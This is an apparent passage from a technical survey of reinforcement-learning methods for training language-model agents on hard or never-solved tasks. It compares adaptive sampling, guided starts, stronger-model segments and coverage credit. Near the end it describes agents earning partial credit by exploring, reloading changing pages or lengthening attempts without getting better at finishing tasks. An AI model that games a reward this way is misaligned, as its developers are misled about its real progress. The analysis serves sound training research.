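A weight can't amplify a success that the agent never sampled. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder problems more attempts. If the program keeps sampling until the first success, a problem with solve rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 2 at a solve rate of 50% and 100 at 1%. The number of attempts then replaces the factor 1/p.

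Whether hard tasks should get extra attempts depends on the goal. *Reinforce-Ada* derives the split that gives the least noisy update for a fixed total number of attempts. If the goal is the average logarithm of the solve rate, attempts should be proportional to √((1 − p)/p), where p is a task's solve rate, so a task solved 1% of the time gets about ten times as many attempts as one solved 50% of the time. If the goal is the plain average solve rate, attempts should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and the 50% task gets about five times as many as the 1% task. Giving hard tasks more attempts therefore makes sense only for someone who values a gain on a hard task more than an equal gain on an easier one.

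The most successful version works as follows.

1. The program samples answers to every problem in the batch, in rounds.
2. It stops sampling a problem once it has enough correct and enough incorrect answers, or after 32 answers.
3. It estimates the solve rate from all the answers to that problem.
4. It keeps four answers, two correct and two incorrect if possible, and gives them a weight of 1/p in the update.

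If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 34% chance of getting at least one correct answer in four attempts and a 97% chance in 32. At a solve rate of 1%, those chances are 4% and 28%.

For each of four models, this method's average score over four sets of mathematics problems was 1.1 to 2.3 points higher than that of GRPO with four answers per problem. With the smallest model, it scored 47.6%, while GRPO scored 45.3% with four answers, 46.1% with eight and 47.3% with sixteen. The method generated roughly eight to ten answers per problem, so the fairest comparison is with GRPO at eight. Each training step took 2.8 times as long as with four-answer GRPO for the smallest model, and 1.6 times as long for a 7-billion-parameter model.

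The researchers also measured accuracy by difficulty on 5,000 problems from a hard training set. The first column gives the untrained model's success rate over 16 attempts, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

| Success rate in 16 attempts | Problems | Untrained | GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Reinforce-Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 984 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Up to 20% | 3,082 | 8.9 | 46.4 | 46.5 | 48.3 |
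| 20% to 50% | 870 | 29.5 | 65.0 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Above 50% | 63 | 61.5 | 68.7 | 55.8 | 71.5 |

Adaptive sampling added about two points to GRPO's result on the two hardest groups and less than one point on the next hardest. Ordinary GRPO had already produced most of the improvement on all three.

The top row is also less impressive than it looks. The hard training set contained only problems that the untrained model had solved once or twice in an earlier 16 attempts, so the zeros must come from a second round of sampling. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail it 16 times in a row about 19% of the time, which is close to the 984 problems' share of the sample, about 20%. Most of them were probably hard problems that the model could sometimes solve but happened to fail in this round.

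Some of the benefit may come from nearly mastered problems rather than hard ones, because the method also keeps sampling those until it finds enough incorrect answers. After about 300 steps, this made its compute use rise again. A version that stopped after enough correct answers used less compute but scored lower for all four models. For an agent, finding one failure on a task it solves 95% of the time would take 20 attempts on average.

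Sampling can also favor hard problems too much. In another version, the program estimated each problem's solve rate, p, from past results and made the number of attempts proportional to 1/p. Hard problems dominated the batches, and the average reward per answer eventually fell. The researchers preferred to split the 1/p factor, using 1/√p for both the number of attempts and the weight.

### Separate rules for easy and hard tasks

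*DARE* sorts problems into three tiers by difficulty and trains on each tier differently. Because difficulty depends on the current model, *DARE* weights each stored answer from earlier versions by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it. It then uses the weighted failure rate as the problem's difficulty.

| Tier | Estimated solve rate | Attempts | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
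| Easy | above 70% | 4 | small penalty for long correct answers |
| Medium | 20% to 70% | 8 | none |
| Hard | below 20% | 16 | hints, small bonus for long incorrect answers |

For a hard problem, eight of the sixteen attempts include an earlier successful solution as a hint. If no such solution exists, all sixteen attempts are made without a hint. The bonus for long incorrect answers is meant to keep the model from stopping early, and it is small enough that a correct answer always earns more.

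*DARE* raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 to 72.6%, from 67.4% with ordinary GRPO. On the problems the dataset labels hardest, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 53.6% and answers became 12% longer. On the easiest, accuracy fell slightly, from 88.4% to 87.5%. Using the same difficulty estimates solely to choose problems near a 50% solve rate gave 69.8% overall and only 43.3% on the hardest problems, so something in the full method besides task selection must help.

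It is less clear that the hard-tier rules caused the benefit. *DARE* picks problems with a probability proportional to (p(1 − p))⁵⁰ in the published settings. Taken literally, this makes a problem with a 20% solve rate about five billion times less likely to appear than one with a 50% solve rate, so the hard tier would be almost empty. The benefit may come from other parts of the method, or the runs may have used a wider spread of solve rates. All the experiments used single-turn mathematics and programming.

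### Rare tasks and hard steps in agents

The "focal" in FADE's name refers to focal loss, a technique from image recognition that gives less weight to examples a model already handles well. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar aim for agents that use tools over several turns. They argue that common topics and familiar ways of using tools produce many redundant attempts, while successes on rare or difficult cases are scarce. Early mistakes make the imbalance worse, because one bad search query can spoil every later turn.

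Their method, Φ-MPO, adds an objective meant to keep common patterns from dominating, and it learns from pairs of attempts instead of GRPO's advantages. The program samples several attempts at a task and scores each one:

score = reward − 0.05 × (tool calls / most in the group) − 0.05 × (turns / most in the group).

It then makes the choices in the best attempt more probable relative to similar choices in the worst. Truong and colleagues found that Φ-MPO beat an agent trained with a multi-turn version of GRPO on four benchmarks. But the scoring rule could cause trouble on hard tasks, because if every attempt fails, the best score goes to the one with the fewest tool calls and turns. Unless the program skips such groups, the agent will learn to stop sooner on the tasks that need more exploration, which is the opposite of what *DARE*'s bonus is for.

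Difficulty weighting can also apply to steps within a task. *HiDiffTIR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained tool-using agents on 2,215 tasks with known correct tool calls. The training program scores the agent's calls against the correct ones and averages the scores for each call across the group of attempts at the task. It then multiplies the reward for each call by the call's difficulty, which is 1 minus that average.

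In a task like Mei Davis's, all eight attempts might look up the order correctly while only two make the right return call. The look-up has a difficulty of 0 and earns nothing, while the return call has a difficulty of 0.75. In attempts that did better than average, the program also shifts the advantage towards the harder turns. It weights a correct call by 1/√s, where s is the share of attempts that chose the right tool, so the return call gets twice the weight of the look-up. Worse-than-average attempts get the same weight on every turn, so that the penalty for failing stays stable.

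The next table compares this method with GRPO and with MatchTIR, which also scores each turn but gives all correct calls equal value. The FTRL test tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, and the other tests are from BFCL and ToolHop. Scores are in percent.

| Tests and model | Untrained | GRPO | MatchTIR | HiDiffTIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTRL, 4B | 28.8 | 31.5 | 35.4 | 39.5 |
| FTRL, 8B | 31.5 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 40.3 |
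| Other tests, 4B | 31.6 | 35.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 |
| Other tests, 8B | 41.5 | 41.9 | 46.9 | 48.8 |

Scoring individual turns accounts for most of the gain over GRPO in three of the four rows. The difficulty weighting seems to add one or two points in those rows and about four in the other. The method needs the correct tool calls for every training task, which many agent tasks lack, although Guo and colleagues describe it as needing no additional supervision. It also normalizes scores within each group, as GRPO does, so it makes hard steps count for more without giving hard tasks more weight than easy ones.

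### False successes and broken tasks

Any method that magnifies rare successes also magnifies errors in the checker. Suppose a task is impossible but the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the attempts. The task then produces the same pattern of rewards as a real task with a solve rate of 1%. MaxRL would give a lone false success in a group of eight an advantage of 7, and extra attempts would make a false success more likely. If the checker is reliable, an impossible task never produces a success, so it has no effect through weights. But under adaptive sampling it would use the maximum number of attempts every time the training program drew it.

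Screening the tasks beforehand reduces both problems. *Reinforce-Ada* left out every problem that the untrained model failed 16 times in a row. A milder weighting limits the damage from the remaining errors because it keeps any single success from dominating the update. With Power α = 2, a lone success in a group of eight has an advantage of about 0.77 before any overall rescaling.

### Lower success on a single attempt

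Pass@k training can lower pass@1, as it did in the interference experiments described earlier. That is a serious cost for an agent that gets only one try at booking a flight or changing a database. Barakat and colleagues show that a small step of pass@k training changes average pass@1 in proportion to

average of [ k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × a ],

where a is the task's agreement score, which is negative if improving that task makes the agent worse on average. Pass@1 falls when the hard tasks have negative scores and the weighting lets them outvote the rest.

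In a hypothetical task set, 90% of tasks have a solve rate of 70% and an agreement score of 1, while the other 10% have a solve rate of 5% and a score of −2. The plain average is +0.7, so ordinary training raises pass@1. Pass@8 training multiplies the easy tasks' scores by about 0.002 and the hard tasks' scores by 5.6, so the average drops to −1.1 and pass@1 falls. With pass@2 training, the factors are 0.6 and 1.9, and the average is +0.16, so pass@1 still rises. The risk to pass@1 therefore depends on how strongly the tasks conflict and how heavily the weighting favors hard tasks.

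The experiments by Decugis and colleagues only partly fit this. On the programming problems, pass@8 training lowered the smaller model's pass@1 from the 37.4% achieved with Dr. GRPO to 33.8%, while Power α = 2 raised it. But this mild weighting did badly when the larger model was trained on programming and tested on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. Its pass@1 was 41.2%, compared with 58.4% for Dr. GRPO and 64.6% for a version of FADE, and its pass@100 was slightly lower than Dr. GRPO's. Developers who try these weightings should track pass@1 on tasks outside the training set as well as pass@k on hard ones.

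### Solve rates near zero

More attempts can help with tasks that only appear unsolvable. *Reinforce-Ada* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26.5% of a set of mathematics problems in one attempt and 81.3% at least once in 256. Many groups in which every attempt failed were therefore a result of sampling too little. For an agent, sampling that much could take thousands of turns per task.

Extra attempts become impractical when a task is too hard. If the agent solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 32 contains a success only 0.3% of the time, so there is rarely a success for MaxRL to weight heavily. *DARE*'s hints don't help either, because they require an earlier success. The agent can improve on such a task only by practicing other tasks or by using a method that learns from failed attempts.

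## What can be learned when every attempt fails?

An agent needs more than its own complete attempts and their final rewards to learn directly from a task on which every attempt fails. Researchers have tried replaying the opening of a known solution, having a stronger model write a few turns, reusing the agent's own rare successes, and giving credit for partial progress. They tested all of these methods by training multi-turn agents.

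### Starting near the end of a solved attempt

An agent that almost always fails a 100-turn task may still be able to finish the last few turns. If a program replays the first 86 turns of a successful attempt, an agent that gets 95% of its turns right has only 14 left and finishes about half the time. As the agent improves, the program can replay fewer turns.

This idea is older than language-model agents. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists "learning from easy missions" as one of the earliest examples. The agent starts close to the goal, and later tasks move the start further away. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) automated this by taking random actions from starting points the agent could already handle to produce new ones slightly further from the goal. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022), another policy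 begins the task and the learner finishes it, doing more of it once its performance passes a threshold.

Taking random actions from a finished software repair is unlikely to produce a sensible half-finished one, so replaying a recorded solution is more practical for language-model agents. Kim and colleagues, whose test of dynamic sampling was described earlier, did this with agents that call software tools. *Agent-G²* (2026) is a related method that also controls how much of a task the agent must complete itself.

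Each round of training in Kim and colleagues' study has four steps.

1. A program resets the environment and replays a successful attempt up to a chosen handoff. The agent sees those actions and their results as its history, but not the rest of the solution.
2. The agent tries 16 times to finish the task from there.
3. The checker scores the final outcome, and GRPO compares the 16 attempts. The update covers only what the agent wrote.
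4. A rule chooses the handoff for the next group at that task.

Each task consists of several user requests, and each request may take more than one tool call. To make a payment, for example, the agent may have to look up the recipient and then transfer the money. Kim and colleagues compared two settings, one that allowed handoffs only between requests and one that allowed them between any two tool calls. Across 100 training tasks, the first gave 366 possible handoffs and the second gave 557.

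They also compared three rules for moving the handoff.

- **Threshold:** the handoff moves earlier after 12 or more successes in 16, moves later after one or none, and otherwise stays where it is.
- **Uniform:** the program picks a handoff at random, whatever the results so far.
- **Bandit:** the program uses Thompson sampling, as the PAC curriculum does, to estimate how likely each handoff is to give a mixed group. Nine times out of ten it takes the earliest handoff whose probability is within 0.1 of the best. Otherwise it tries one with the fewest observations.

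The bandit favors early handoffs, which makes the agent do as much of the task as it can learn from. A handoff with a 14% solve rate gives a mixed group 91% of the time, so the bandit favors it over a later handoff with a 50% solve rate.

The table shows average success rates, in percent, on complete BFCL tasks without a guide. The last three columns cover task categories absent from training. Except in the second row, guided training began just before the user's last request.

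| Handoffs and rule | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | New, 1.7B | New, 4B | New, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guide (GRPO) | 22.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 | 15.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Requests, threshold, from the beginning | 22.0 | 53.7 | 55.0 | – | – | – |
| Requests, threshold | 24.3 | 55.0 | 59.0 | 14.8 | 34.7 | 46.1 |
| Requests, bandit | 23.0 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 17.2 | 35.1 | 46.2 |
| Tool calls, threshold | 23.3 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 19.0 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
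| Tool calls, uniform | 29.0 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 19.0 | 36.9 | 45.8 |
| Tool calls, bandit | 30.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 | 19.8 | 42.7 | 49.7 |

With the same threshold rule, starting near the end beat starting at the beginning by 1.3 to 4.0 points. Having more handoffs to choose from did not help by itself. The bandit with tool-call handoffs scored highest in every column, but on the trained category it beat random handoffs by only 3, 10 and 14 successes in 300 trials. Kim and colleagues trained each agent once, so the ranking of methods with similar scores could easily change if the training were repeated.

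The largest model's results are the most relevant to unsolved tasks. After plain GRPO, the model solved 52.0% of tasks on average and 54% at least once in three trials, so it was solving nearly the same tasks every time. After guided training with the bandit, it solved 60.7% on average and 73% at least once. Dynamic sampling raised the share solved at least once to 67%, so some of this gain may not require a guide. For the two smaller models, the guide increased the number of tasks solved at least once by only six and four out of 100.

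During the largest model's training, the share of groups in which every attempt failed fell from 43% to 23% under GRPO and from 33% to 12% with the bandit. Part of the difference is automatic, because an agent that starts near the end of a task has fewer chances to go wrong. The lower share means that more groups gave a training signal, but the evidence that the agent learned to solve tasks on its own comes only from the tests on complete tasks.

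Guided starts also helped in AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. With the threshold rule and handoffs between blocks of code, the agent succeeded on 47.2% of the normal test, compared with 43.1% under GRPO, and on 22.3% of the harder test, compared with 20.9%. Training used about 21% less GPU time, probably because the agent had less to write.

A guide can take the agent past a step that it nearly always gets wrong, but the agent gets no training on the replayed actions. Suppose it gets the third turn right only 1% of the time. Practice from later starts could make it perfect at everything else, but once the handoff moves back before the third turn, all 16 attempts will fail in about 85% of groups of 16. Guided starts therefore work better for tasks that are too long than for tasks with one step the agent can't do.

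### Letting a stronger model write a few turns

Hou and colleagues' method, SPLICE, can train the agent on the missing step when every attempt in a group fails. It uses GRPO for groups with both passes and failures, and skips groups where every attempt passes.

1. The program picks one of the failed attempts at random. A stronger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, reads the attempt and the checker's feedback and chooses a point to return to.
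2. From that point, the stronger model writes three alternative segments, called options. Each can be at most 30% as long as an average attempt.
3. After each option, the agent takes over and tries three times to finish the task. The option's value, Q, is the share of these continuations that succeed.
4. The program discards options with a value of zero and trains the agent to imitate the rest, with weights proportional to exp((Q − mean) / standard deviation).

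The value depends on what the agent can do after the option, not on what the stronger model could do. A clever segment has little or no influence if it leaves the agent in a position it can't handle.

One training task concerned dask, a Python library for processing large datasets. Saving an empty array in the Zarr format caused a division by zero. In the failed attempt, the agent changed a size setting from zero to one, which fixed the reported example. The code passed 471 existing tests and one of the two new ones. It failed the other because an internal function still tried to write empty blocks, so the reward was zero.

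The stronger model returned to the end of turn 20, before the agent had changed any of the library's code. Its first option changed only the outer interface, and the agent failed all three continuations. The second investigated the problem further, and the agent succeeded in one of three. The third made the internal function guard against empty blocks, and the agent succeeded in all three. The values were therefore 0, 1/3 and 1. The program dropped the first option and gave the others weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

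When two options with different values survive, these weights depend only on which is better. Values of 2/3 and 1 would also get 0.12 and 0.88, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. With only three continuations, an option from which the agent succeeds 20% of the time will also fail all three about half the time, and the program will discard it.

SPLICE made no difference on the easy software tasks, which the agent had already mastered. After training, it more than doubled GRPO's solve rate on the medium tasks (24.8% compared with 10.9%) and the hard ones (15.4% compared with 6.4%). About 81% of attempts at the initially failed tasks still received no reward.

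The next table compares SPLICE with methods that use complete solutions from the same stronger model. The tests are SWE-bench Verified (software repair) and BrowseComp-Plus (research questions that need many searches). Scores are in percent. ReLIFT requests a full solution whenever every attempt in a group fails, and trains on the solutions that pass the checker.

| Training | Software, 8B | Research, 8B | Software, 9B | Research, 9B |
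|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 16.4 | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| GRPO | 15.9 | 20.2 | 58.4 | 46.2 |
| Imitating full solutions | 21.5 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 48.2 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 24.4 | 26.7 | 59.9 | 49.4 |
| ReLIFT | 19.7 | 23.5 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| SPLICE | 25.7 | 29.3 | 61.2 | 50.7 |

For the 8B model, which started out much weaker, imitation alone beat GRPO by 4 to 6 points. Much of SPLICE's advantage over GRPO may therefore come simply from having successful behaviour to imitate. SPLICE beat imitation followed by GRPO by only 1.3 to 2.6 points, with standard deviations between runs of up to 1.7.

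Some evidence still suggests that short segments are better training material than full solutions. ReLIFT obtained at least one success from 55.1% of its requests to the stronger model and SPLICE from only 30.7%, but the agent trained with SPLICE later solved more of the initially failed tasks (18.9% against 15.9%). In another experiment, the stronger model also finished the tasks itself. The agent scored 26.2% on SWE-bench Verified when trained only on the short segments and 22.3% when also trained on the successful endings. Hou and colleagues suggest that long solutions take the agent into situations it wouldn't reach by itself, so it learns less that it can use.

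Testing the options mattered more than finding the exact mistake. When the agent imitated a single untested option, its score fell from 25.7% to 21.2%. When the program chose the return point at random, the score was 24.4%, a drop about as large as the variation between runs. With options a third as long, the score was 18.2%, probably because they seldom got the agent far enough to finish.

These comparisons used the same tasks for every method but not the same amount of computation. SPLICE can need nine extra continuations for each all-fail group, as well as hardware to run the stronger model. Using those resources for more ordinary attempts would rarely have helped, though. At a solve rate of 0.5%, the average for the medium tasks before training, nine more attempts have only a 4% chance of including a success. A bigger limitation is that SPLICE needs a stronger model, which a developer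 training the strongest available model doesn't have.

### Building on a rare success

Zhao and colleagues instead take the correct actions from the agent's own successes. Their method, TriGRPO, can branch on a task only after at least one of the current attempts at it has succeeded.

In ALFWorld, the program begins with eight attempts per task and stores the states and actions of any that succeed. If another attempt at the same task reaches a stored state and the agent is about to act differently, the program creates a branch from that point. The original attempt continues with the agent's chosen action, while the branch takes the stored action and the agent carries on from there. The branch's advantage is its reward minus the original's, so it is +1 if only the branch succeeds and −1 if only the original does. The agent also learns to imitate the stored action, with less emphasis later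 in training.

Zhao and colleagues show that actions from successful attempts are on average at least as good as the agent's usual ones. Let q be the probability of success after a given action, and h the average of q over the actions the agent might take. Switching to an action from a successful attempt raises the probability of success by an average of

Var(q) / h.

Suppose the agent opens the fridge in 10% of attempts and succeeds in half of those. In the other 90% it examines the bed and never succeeds. Then h is 5%. Every successful attempt opened the fridge, so copying one raises the probability of success from 5% to 50%. The formula gives the same gain, 0.0225 / 0.05 = 0.45. The formula holds only if the two attempts are in the same state, including anything relevant that the agent can't see.

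For an all-fail group, TriGRPO has a different source of signal. It compares each reward with a reference value based on past results at that task and at tasks of the same type:

reference = (n × task average + 8 × type average) / (n + 8),

where n is the number of earlier attempts at the task. If the agent has failed a task eight times but solves 40% of similar ones, the reference is 0.2, and another failure gets a negative advantage. This discourages what the agent has been doing but doesn't tell it what to do instead.

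Zhao and colleagues tested the TriGRPO-trained agent without any stored actions on the same 128 ALFWorld tasks as the GRPO baseline described earlier. It outperformed GRPO only on the harder tasks. On the 40 tasks that the untrained model had never solved, it succeeded in 70.6% of trials, compared with 38.1% for GRPO. It solved 36 of these tasks at least once in four trials and 17 every time, compared with 27 and 7 for GRPO. On the 50 tasks with a low but nonzero initial solve rate, it succeeded in 84.5% of trials, compared with 69.0% for GRPO. The two methods tied on the easiest 38 tasks.

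These tasks weren't in training, so the agent never branched on them and must have learned from successes at other chores. The result shows that learning from rare successes can transfer to tasks the agent has never solved, but not that TriGRPO can produce a first success when the agent can't solve anything similar.

Branching also contributes less to the improvement than the reference value from past results. In ALFWorld, the full method scored 93.8%, compared with 89.8% without the comparison between branches, 81.9% without the reference value, and 72.9% for plain GRPO. The run without branch comparisons still imitated the stored actions, so the 4-point drop may understate what branching adds. On a model from another family, TriGRPO scored 84.4%, slightly below the 87.5% of GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state.

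Exact matching works well in a text game, where the same room has the same description and available commands. On a live website, two attempts may never reach the same state, and the program can't necessarily restore an earlier one. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method with a looser comparison, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO). It converts each situation and action into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives a higher advantage to steps that resemble those in successful attempts.

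One version of HPO uses only successes from current training, so it cannot update when there are none. The offline version still can, because it keeps a fixed set of earlier successes. In TextCraft, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 81% with GRPO, 84% with the first version and 86% with the offline one. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the scores were 87%, 93% and 93%. The stored successes did not improve the larger model's score, perhaps because it failed less often.

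The stored successes came from the untrained model's own attempts, so they include no solutions to tasks it could never solve. On those tasks, the program can only look for steps that resemble good steps from other tasks. Such matches can be wrong, since a call to the right tool with the wrong order number closely resembles the correct call.

### Credit for partial progress

Credit for subgoals, which helped with the longest household chores, requires someone to define the subgoals. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, use a simpler measure. They give an attempt credit for each turn that leads to an observation the agent hasn't yet seen in that attempt. Its coverage is

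P = (number of different observations − 1) / number of turns.

Their method, CovGPO, uses coverage only when every reward in a group is zero. For those groups, it sets each attempt's advantage to λ × (P − group mean) / group standard deviation, where λ is at most 0.3 in the main experiments. Other groups keep their usual advantages.

In an example from the paper, an agent must cool a tomato and put it on the countertop. It fails in all four attempts, each ten turns long.

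| What the agent does | Turns that change the observation | New observations | Coverage | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cools the tomato, then runs out of turns | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | +1.46 |
| Opens the fridge, then wanders | 6 | 5 | 0.5 | +0.37 |
| Goes back and forth between two rooms | 9 | 2 | 0.2 | −0.73 |
| Repeats commands that do nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.10 |

Counting every change of observation would rank the third attempt first. Counting only new ones puts it below the two that explored more.

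With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding CovGPO to GRPO raised average success in ALFWorld from 72.8% to 74.5%. Adding it to GiGPO raised success from 86.7% to 92.2%. The next table shows where the gains occurred.

| Chore | GRPO | With CovGPO | GiGPO | With CovGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 85.3 | 84.1 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 53.7 | 76.3 | 67.5 | 74.5 |
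| Clean and place | 84.5 | 74.8 | 94.8 | 98.4 |
| Heat and place | 78.2 | 69.6 | 94.4 | 95.9 |
| Cool and place | 59.7 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 90.6 |
| Move two objects | 53.5 | 50.8 | 76.4 | 90.9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the gains concentrate on hard chores. This is true for GiGPO, where the three lowest-scoring chores gained 7 to 14.5 points and the rest gained less than 4. With GRPO, two of those three chores gained more than 20 points, but the third, moving two objects, got slightly worse, as did the easier chores. Scores for some chores varied by 10 points or more between runs, so the average is more reliable than the scores for individual chores. With a 7-billion-parameter model, CovGPO added about two points to either method.

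Coverage apparently does more than add random variation. Replacing it with random scores lowered GiGPO's success to between 77% and 84%, depending on the rule for when to use them, and reversing the coverage ranking lowered it to 22.7%. However, success varied with λ in a way that is hard to explain, from 92.2% at λ = 0.3 to 78.3% at 0.5 and 91.4% at 1.0. Anyone using the method in a new environment would have to test λ again.

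It's also doubtful that high coverage means the agent is closer to success. Yang and colleagues took 246 pairs of failed attempts and let the agent continue each attempt for another 25 turns. It succeeded 11 times from the higher-coverage attempts and 8 times from the lower-coverage ones, which isn't a clear difference. CovGPO may work mostly by discouraging repetition, which gives the agent more chances to find, by luck, a success that GRPO can reinforce.

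### When partial credit rewards activity

An agent can see many new things without making progress on the task. Suppose it succeeds in one attempt after five turns and three different observations, and fails in another after ten turns and seven different observations. Coverage is 0.4 for the success and 0.6 for the failure. If the program always added coverage to the reward-based advantage and gave it enough weight, the failed attempt would score higher than the successful one.

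Yang and colleagues tested giving coverage credit to every group. With GRPO, this lowered success in ALFWorld to 68.3%, compared with 72.8% without any coverage credit. Limiting the credit to groups where every attempt failed avoided this loss, and it also means the credit is used less often as the agent improves. In one run with GiGPO, CovGPO used coverage in 29.4% of its comparison groups early in training and 4.7% at the end.

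In all-fail groups, credit for a near miss can reinforce the mistake that caused it. The paper's appendix gives an example in which an agent has to step forward twice and has a 50% chance of doing so each time. It can fail by staying put twice, by staying and then stepping forward, or by stepping forward and then staying. The last two failures get equal credit because each reaches one new place. But when the agent steps forward and then stays, it also gets credit for staying put when one more step would have finished the task. On average, the update makes that final step less likely, and only successful attempts can correct this.

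The risk is probably greater with realistic tools. In Mei Davis's task, an agent could earn coverage by looking up products that Davis never mentioned. A web page with a clock or changing advertisements would count as new every time the agent reloaded it, because CovGPO compares the exact text. Impossible tasks also become more harmful, because the agent can keep earning coverage credit for exploration indefinitely, with no success to turn it off.

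Subgoals are safer if the task requires them and the agent can earn credit for each only once. With any kind of partial credit, the rate of complete successes is the main measure to watch. If attempts get longer or partial scores rise while that rate stays flat, the agent is probably learning to earn partial credit without getting better at completing the task.

### What each method requires

All these studies tested the trained agents from the start of each task, without replayed actions or a stronger model, but their training requirements differ a lot.

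| Method | Source of help | Has to restart mid-attempt | Has to recognise states | Signal when all attempts at a task fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided starts | A successful reference attempt | Yes | No | Yes, from a later start |
| SPLICE | A stronger model | Yes | No | Yes, if an option leads to success |
| TriGRPO | The agent's own successes | Yes | Yes, exactly | Only from past results |
| Offline HPO | Stored successes | No | Approximately | Yes, from similar steps |
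| CovGPO | None | No | Yes, within an attempt | Yes, if coverage differs |

Restarting is easy for a search agent whose tools keep no state, because the program can reuse the recorded history. A software agent needs a saved copy of its environment or a reliable way to repeat its earlier actions. Neither is possible if an action has sent a real email or charged a real card, so this kind of training mostly has to take place in simulations.

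No study compares all these methods on the same tasks. The closest comparison is on ALFWorld, where the TriGRPO and CovGPO papers report the same baseline scores. TriGRPO reached 88.3% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 93.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one, while GiGPO with CovGPO reached 92.2% and 92.5%. Neither method is clearly better, and the two papers may have chosen their final models differently.

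For a task with a known solution, guided starts are the natural first choice because they need no stronger model and can reduce training time. For tasks without one, Kim and colleagues suggest that another model could write solutions and the environment could check them, but they didn't test this. If the agent fails because it lacks a fact, replaying actions will help only if they reveal the fact, and a stronger model will help only if it knows the fact or can find it. Coverage credit might lead the agent to a document containing the answer, if one exists.
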